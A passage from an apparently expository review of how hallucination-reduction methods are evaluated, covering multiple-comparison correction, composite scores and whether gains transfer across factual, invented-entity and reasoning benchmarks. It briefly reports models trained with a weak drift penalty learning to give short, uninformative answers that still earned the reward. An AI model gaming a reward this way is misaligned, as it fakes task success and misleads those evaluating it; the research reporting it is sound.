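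### Testing several benchmarks at once

If an intervention does nothing, a test at the usual 5% level will still show a significant effect one time in twenty. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer who ran all ten and published only the best result could make a useless method look effective.

Holm's method corrects for the higher chance of a false positive when an intervention is tested on several benchmarks. The tester sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the intervention had no effect) from smallest to largest. With four benchmarks, the smallest must be below 5%/4, the next below 5%/3, the next below 5%/2 and the last below 5%. The tester stops at the first one that fails and treats it and the rest as unproven. *evalci* (2026) presents software that applies the correction to every comparison,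 including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that an intervention is harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect the damage. For general ability, it is better to set a limit on the acceptable loss in advance, as Raj did, and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it.

#### A complete set of results

The next table shows hypothetical results for one steering method at a fixed strength, with 1,000 questions in each row. In the entity test, the right response is to reject the invented name. A separate set of questions about real names measures coverage.

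| Test | Score | n01 | n10 | Repair rate | Harm rate | Paired statistic | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy: short questions | 50% → 53% | 80 | 50 | 16% | 10% | 2.6 | 90% → 86% |
| Entity hallucination: invented names | 60% → 72% | 150 | 30 | 38% | 5% | 8.9 | 96% → 89% |
| Reasoning consistency: answer-step agreement | 90% → 88% | 20 | 40 | 20% | 4% | −2.6 | 100% → 100% |
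| General ability: arithmetic | 80% → 79% | 30 | 40 | 15% | 5% | −1.2 | 100% → 100% |

Out of every 100 short questions, the model now gets 3 more right, leaves 4 more unanswered, and gets 33 wrong instead of 40. One in ten of the answers that used to be right is now wrong or missing, so users will notice some losses.

The model is much better at rejecting invented names, but it also declines 11% of questions about real names, up from 4%, so some of the improvement is extra caution. It contradicts its own steps in 12% of answers, up from 10%.

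The first three changes remain significant after Holm's correction. The change in arithmetic doesn't, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The method would pass if the tester had allowed a loss of up to three points, but fail if the limit were one. If answers also take 30% longer, the tester should report that too.

### Should there be a single score?

Ranking fifty models by reading fifty tables like this one is impractical, and a developer choosing between two methods needs some way to weigh gains against losses. A composite score makes the weights explicit, whereas someone who reads the table and decides that the method is worth using has also weighed the results, but without saying how.

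The weights don't always matter much. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. Under three different sets of weights, the top four models and the bottom one kept their places, and only closely matched models in the middle changed order. A composite works well in cases like this, where the better models tend to score higher on every component.

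In other composite scores, the weights can change which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Choosing the weights at random changed the top model 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so the average effectively counted one ability twice. A hallucination composite could easily overcount abstention in the same way if several of its benchmarks reward it.

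Models with similar averages can also have different strengths. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs swapped ranks between science questions and questions about art and sports.

In the hypothetical results, a plain average of the three hallucination scores rises from 66.7 to 71.0, almost entirely because the model invents fewer names. A company that uses the model mainly for calculations might give reasoning consistency a weight of 80% and the others 10% each. Its weighted average would fall slightly, from 83.0 to 82.9. Both averages are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model contradicts itself more often.

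*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images, uses a harmonic mean, which gives more influence to a model's weakest scores so that one high score can't make up for a very low one. It would not help here. Reasoning consistency was the model's best score, so a harmonic mean would give its decline even less weight, and the composite would rise by 5.2 points instead of 4.3.

A composite score is reasonable for choosing a model when the weights reflect a particular use and the separate scores appear beside it. It is poor evidence that a method reduces hallucination, because it can rise while one kind of hallucination gets worse. Limits on each score are often more useful than weights. If the developer had decided in advance that answer-step agreement could fall by at most one point, this method would fail at its current strength regardless of its average, and the next step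 would be to try weaker steering.

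## Do gains on one kind of benchmark carry over to the others?

The hypothetical steering method did better than the baseline on facts and on invented names, but it contradicted its own reasoning steps more often. Few researchers have tested a real method on all three kinds of benchmark, so the evidence on whether gains carry over comes from studies that each cover part of the question, mostly with small open models.

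### Recoverable and persistent errors

Whether a gain carries over depends partly on why the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues examined this with 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. When a model got a question wrong, they asked the question again in up to 30 rewordings, with different instructions and decoding settings.

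An error is *recoverable* (Kim and colleagues call it a "semantic illusion") if at least one version of the question produces the right answer, and *persistent* (a "confabulation") if every version produces a confident wrong one. In a third group, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% fell into the uncertain group. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut the persistent share to 4% and raised the uncertain share to 32%. So the models could express doubt about most of the facts they persistently got wrong, but rarely did unless the prompt suggested it.

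Recoverable errors can still be hard to recover. For the median recoverable question, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The labels also depend on how many rewordings the tester tries, since an extra one can change an error from persistent to recoverable but never the reverse. In practice, the labels stabilized after about ten rewordings.

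Methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. They missed about a third of the errors of each kind, so they corrected roughly a fifth of all recoverable errors and at most 4% of all persistent ones.

Methods that add outside knowledge did much better, correcting about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, but they still did worse on persistent errors than on recoverable ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model lacks. All these figures are repair rates, without the matching harm rates.

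Suppose a method fixes 30% of recoverable errors and 4% of persistent ones. If 80 of every 100 errors on a benchmark are recoverable, the method fixes about 25 of the 100. If only 20 are recoverable, it fixes about 9. The same method at the same strength could therefore look nearly three times as effective on one factual benchmark as on another.

#### Steering and missing knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found a similar pattern with activation steering. They sorted the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by whether the model had the relevant knowledge. They counted a model as having the knowledge if it consistently answered the direct question correctly but got it wrong after an equivalent prompt, and as lacking it if it consistently failed the direct question.

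Steering reduced errors by as much as 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not. This makes sense because steering changes how a model uses what it has learned but doesn't supply new facts. The smaller gains may be due to chance, or to knowledge the model had but didn't show when asked directly.

Simhi and colleagues assumed that steering needs existing knowledge, and used the result to check how they had sorted the errors. But they had sorted them by questioning the models, not by steering them, so the difference is still evidence for the assumption. Their comparison is also cleaner than Kim's in one respect, because Kim's rule counts an error as recoverable even if the model answers only one of 30 rewordings correctly, and such a model would not pass a test of consistent knowledge.

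#### What researchers usually test

Most papers don't separate these cases. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 15% of them, the researchers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge. Most of these (11% of all 91) had not checked whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would have fixed the errors.

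The audit also helps explain why there is little evidence about reasoning. Of the 91 papers, 36 define hallucination as any factual error, 32 as a confident or plausible error, and 19 as a departure from a supplied source. Only four define it as inconsistency within a response.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Nineteen said that one of the most important ways to sort hallucinations is by whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Few chose the type of task. If they are right, a gain should carry over best between benchmarks where models fail for the same reason, even if one benchmark tests facts and the other tests reasoning. But the sample is small, and the answers are opinions about causes, not measurements.

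### From one test of truth to another

A gain can shrink even when the questions stay the same. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called ACT on TruthfulQA. ACT steers more strongly when the model's internal state looks less truthful, and uses different steering directions for different clusters of questions.

With ACT, the original LLaMA 7B's share of true answers rose from 24% to 58%, the 142% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The combined score for truth and informativeness rose less, from 23.1% to 42.3%. Together, these scores imply that informativeness fell from about 96% to 73%.

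On the multiple-choice version, MC1, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 28.8%, so most of the improvement in written answers did not carry over to ranking supplied answers. LLaMA 3 8B had similar results, gaining 10.5 points on the combined score and 3.9 on MC1.

A change to a system can also raise accuracy on one test of short factual answers and lower it on another. Huang describes a retrieval system, ASTUTE RAG, that can label each passage with its source. Adding the labels, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA.

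Retrieval sometimes improves the surrounding details of a reply as well as its main answer. Huang also reports on FreshPrompt, which gave search results to GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model, for questions about changing facts. Accuracy rose by 31.4 points when graders looked mainly at the central answer, and by 47 points when they checked every claim in the reply. Search evidently helped with both the answer and the details, perhaps because the same pages supplied them.

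### From truth to reasoning

Researchers developed DoLa and ITI mainly to make models more truthful. TruthX, another steering method, edits the model's internal states in a learned "truthful" space. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, USteer, with all three on reasoning tests.

Besides GSM8K and StrategyQA, the tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The next table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary decoding, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published scores and covers all 3,023 questions.

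| Model | Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DoLa | +0.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 | −6.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ITI | +3.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TruthX | +2.1 | +3.1 | +0.7 | −1.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | DoLa | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | ITI | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TruthX | +0.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
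| Qwen 2.5 14B | DoLa | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ITI | −0.2 | +3.5 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | TruthX | 0.0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

The effects are small and inconsistent. On Llama 3.2 1B, DoLa raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.19% to 36.39% but lowered it on AQuA from 37.80% to 31.50%, although both benchmarks test mathematics. With the two Qwen models, none of the three methods changed overall accuracy by as much as one point. By comparison, in DoLa's original tests on TruthfulQA, which used different models, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 points.

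#### How much of this is chance?

Many of the differences are within sampling error. Liu and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about ±6 points for scores on StrategyQA (229 questions) and AQuA (254 questions), and less than ±3 points for most scores on the larger sets. They acknowledge that they cannot make firm claims of statistical significance with these intervals.

The paired test is more sensitive, but it requires the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, and the published scores give only the net change. DoLa's net loss of 16 questions on AQuA would be significant only if 66 or fewer of the 254 answers changed. Its net gain of 29 questions on GSM8K would be significant only if 218 or fewer of the 1,319 answers changed. Altering how a very small model picks every token could easily change more answers than that.

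ITI's gain on CommonsenseQA with Llama 3.2 1B is more convincing. The net gain is 43 questions, which would be significant unless more than 481 of the 1,221 answers changed. But CommonsenseQA depends heavily on everyday knowledge, so the model may be using facts better rather than reasoning better.

The AQuA scores for ITI and TruthX on the 14-billion-parameter model don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 254, so they may contain misprints.

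#### USteer's own results

USteer works by increasing the model's confidence. As the model writes each token, USteer shifts the internal states of some of the upper layers towards the token those layers currently predict. Accuracy over all the questions rose by 2.6 points with Llama 3.2 1B, 1.3 with Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.8 with Qwen 2.5 14B.

Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of USteer separately for each dataset (for Llama, from 0.03 on AQuA to 0.3 on GSM8K), so these results don't show that a gain from one strength setting carries over to all the datasets.

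The gains were largest where the model was least confident. On Llama, DoLa raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the least confident quarter of the questions and, judging by the overall figure, lowered it by about 0.3 points on the rest. ITI also helped more on the least confident quarter, raising accuracy by 5.1 points there and about 1.1 points elsewhere. This fits with Kim's finding that some errors are much easier to correct than others, although a model also tends to have more errors to correct when its confidence is low.

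#### Accuracy is not consistency

The table shows only final-answer accuracy, so it can't show whether any of these methods made the reasoning more consistent.

Some evidence suggests that USteer makes answers more stable. When Liu and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8, the average number of different answers fell from 2.15 to 1.96 with USteer. On CommonsenseQA at the same temperature, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.4%. So a method can make answers both more stable and more accurate. But making a model more confident would make its answers more alike even if it didn't make them truer, and Liu and colleagues warn that USteer can reinforce confident errors.

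The comparison shows that methods developed for truthfulness do little to improve accuracy on these reasoning tests. However, it lacks truthfulness scores for the same models at the same settings, so it can't show whether a particular gain in truthfulness carries over to reasoning. That would require measuring both changes together.

### Training a model to avoid errors

Training can change a model more deeply than steering, so its effects could spread further. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models with Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). The model writes a response, and a second model compares it with retrieved web documents. The reward is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

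#### Short answers

Chen and colleagues tested short answers on PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure entities, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model in per cent, some of them calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective error |
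|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 77.7 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 50.6 |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 39.1 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers and lost only a few right ones. Selective error also fell, so the model was not just declining questions at random. The gain came from choosing when to answer rather than from learning more facts. When Chen and colleagues made the model answer every question, its accuracy barely changed, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

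A comparison at equal coverage, like the one Zhang and colleagues made for TruthRL, would show how much of this a confidence threshold could have achieved without training.

#### Long answers

The improvement extended to long answers. In biographies, the share of claims that were wrong or unsupported fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but almost all of the lost claims were wrong or unsupported, and the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after).

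This result depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak in another experiment, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers that still earned the reward.

Gains from other training methods carried over less well between long and short answers. Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own earlier responses to prefer the more factual one. A third approach used VeriScore, the share of claims that the retrieved evidence supports, as the reward.

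The next table shows changes in percentage points. The first two result columns are hallucination rates, meaning the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported for long answers and the share of questions answered wrongly for short ones. Reasoning is the average accuracy on three tests, including GSM8K. Chat quality is the score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares responses to everyday requests.

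| Model | Training | Long answers | Short answers | Reasoning | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | DPO | −8.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | VeriScore reward | −21.3 | −18.3 | −1.1 | −12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Binary RAR | −24.4 | −33.0 | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | DPO | −7.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | VeriScore reward | −19.3 | −6.5 | −0.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Binary RAR | −28.5 | −26.8 | −0.6 | +1.3 |

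For the smaller model, DPO cut the hallucination rate on long answers by 7.5 points but barely changed it on short ones. The VeriScore reward had the same problem to a lesser degree. It also lowered the larger model's chat score from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to write general statements that were easy to support. Testing only long answers would not have revealed most of these problems.

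#### Reasoning and general skills

The gains in factual accuracy did not consistently extend to reasoning. With Binary RAR, reasoning accuracy rose by 2.1 points for the larger model and fell by 0.6 for the smaller one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the larger model gained 4 points and the smaller one lost 2.4. These opposite changes suggest either noise or an effect that depends on the model.

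There was little sign of serious harm either. The average score on ten tests of general skills rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, so the tests helped determine which version of the model they reported. Most of the changes were far smaller than 10%, but new tests would give stronger evidence that the model kept its skills.

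None of these tests used invented names. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure people might also reject questions about people who never existed, or it might answer as if those people were real.

### Invented entities and other errors

Few studies seem to test the same intervention on invented entities and also on facts or reasoning. HalluHard gives a partial answer. Web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references on research questions but left about half of its claims unsupported.

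*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to covering all three kinds. It divides 9,448 questions into four groups by the cause of the likely error: wrong or outdated knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, and failure to follow instructions about format, length or language.

They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the standard instruction-tuned version and a version trained further on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Their hallucination rate is 100 minus the score on each group, so it counts any failure, including a wrong format. The figures are in per cent.

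| Type of error | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Trained on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 43.2 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| Following instructions | 35.3 | 33.8 | 61.9 |

Training on worked solutions reduced mathematical errors by 5.9 points but increased errors of missing knowledge by 17.6 points, errors of wrong knowledge by 23.9 and failures to follow instructions by 26.6. The standard instruction-tuned version improved slightly on those three types but not on mathematics.

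Only 410 of the 2,078 questions in the missing-knowledge group are about fictional things. The rest are about recent events, private information and specialist subjects, so the published rate for the whole group can't show whether the model became more willing to describe things that don't exist.

The rise in formatting failures also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a model may lose marks for a correct answer that isn't in the requested form. Testing the same model with a more tolerant grader would show how much of the apparent loss of knowledge is real.

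Wu and colleagues also ranked 24 models on the four types of error. The rankings for wrong knowledge and for reasoning errors were the most alike. But similar rankings do not mean that a method that reduces one type of error will also reduce the other. Newer models are often better at both because their developers changed many things at once.

### Does better reasoning make facts worse?

The PRISM results raise the possibility that training a model to reason makes it less reliable about facts. Reasoning models also did worse than most others on PhantomBench's invented names. But a comparison between different models can't show that reasoning was the cause.

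Yu and colleagues searched for better evidence. They looked for a study in which one specified intervention improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability, compared with a matched control. Their criterion is

change in reasoning > *m*₁ and change in factual reliability < −*m*₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the smallest gain and loss that matter, chosen before the test. The statistical uncertainty also has to be small enough to establish both changes.

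For example, suppose a researcher sets both margins at 2 points and finds that reasoning improved by 5 points and factual reliability fell by 3. If the confidence interval for the change in factual reliability runs from −5 to −1, the result doesn't meet the criterion, because the true loss could be less than 2 points.

The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the method. If the method is applied while the model is running, the model and all other settings must stay the same. If it is a training method, both versions must start from the same base model and otherwise be trained the same way. In either case, the questions and graders must also be the same.

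Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources, 34 from their main collection of 312 and 24 from a further search. None met the criterion, even with the requirements for margins and statistical uncertainty relaxed, so small samples and missing error bars were not the only obstacles.

#### Why the candidates fell short

One study compared 12 pairs of models before and after reasoning training. In all four pairs where developers had used example solutions followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward), accuracy improved on both sets of factual questions. In the three pairs with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell on TriviaQA, one of the two sets. How a model is trained to reason may therefore matter more than whether it is. But the developers' data, rewards and other training choices also differed, so the study can't show what caused the changes.

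Another study compared the same Qwen3 model with thinking mode on and off, so differences in training could not explain the results. The model did better overall with thinking on, although it got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly with thinking off. However, the prompts and decoding settings also differed between the two modes, and the study did not separately measure reasoning ability.

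Some reasoning models hallucinated more in long answers than the non-reasoning models they were compared with, but these were different models, and their answers differed in how much detail they gave. In studies that gave a model more time to think, its willingness to answer also changed, so more wrong answers could mean that it attempted more questions rather than that it knew less.

#### What the missing evidence means

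None of those 58 sources contained a matched comparison, so none established this trade-off to the required standard. This is a good reason to doubt a general claim that improving reasoning makes models less factual.

The result of zero out of 58 is not evidence that the trade-off doesn't exist, because a real effect could easily go unnoticed if no study has tested for it properly. Yu and colleagues say their result concerns how researchers designed and reported the studies, and is not a finding of no effect across the field. They selected the sources as likely candidates, so the figure is also not an estimate of how often the trade-off occurs.

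PRISM is a possible counterexample. It compared a base model with a further-trained version on the same questions, and found that the further-trained version was better at mathematical reasoning but made far more knowledge errors. However, Wu and colleagues did not set margins in advance or give confidence intervals for these results. They also didn't train a control version on a similar amount of material without worked reasoning, so any narrow training might have made the model forget facts or ignore instructions, regardless of what it taught about reasoning.

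The criterion also excludes interventions that improve factual accuracy, whether they damage or improve reasoning. The 58 sources therefore can't establish whether gains in factual accuracy carry over to reasoning, which a developer trying to reduce hallucination needs to know.
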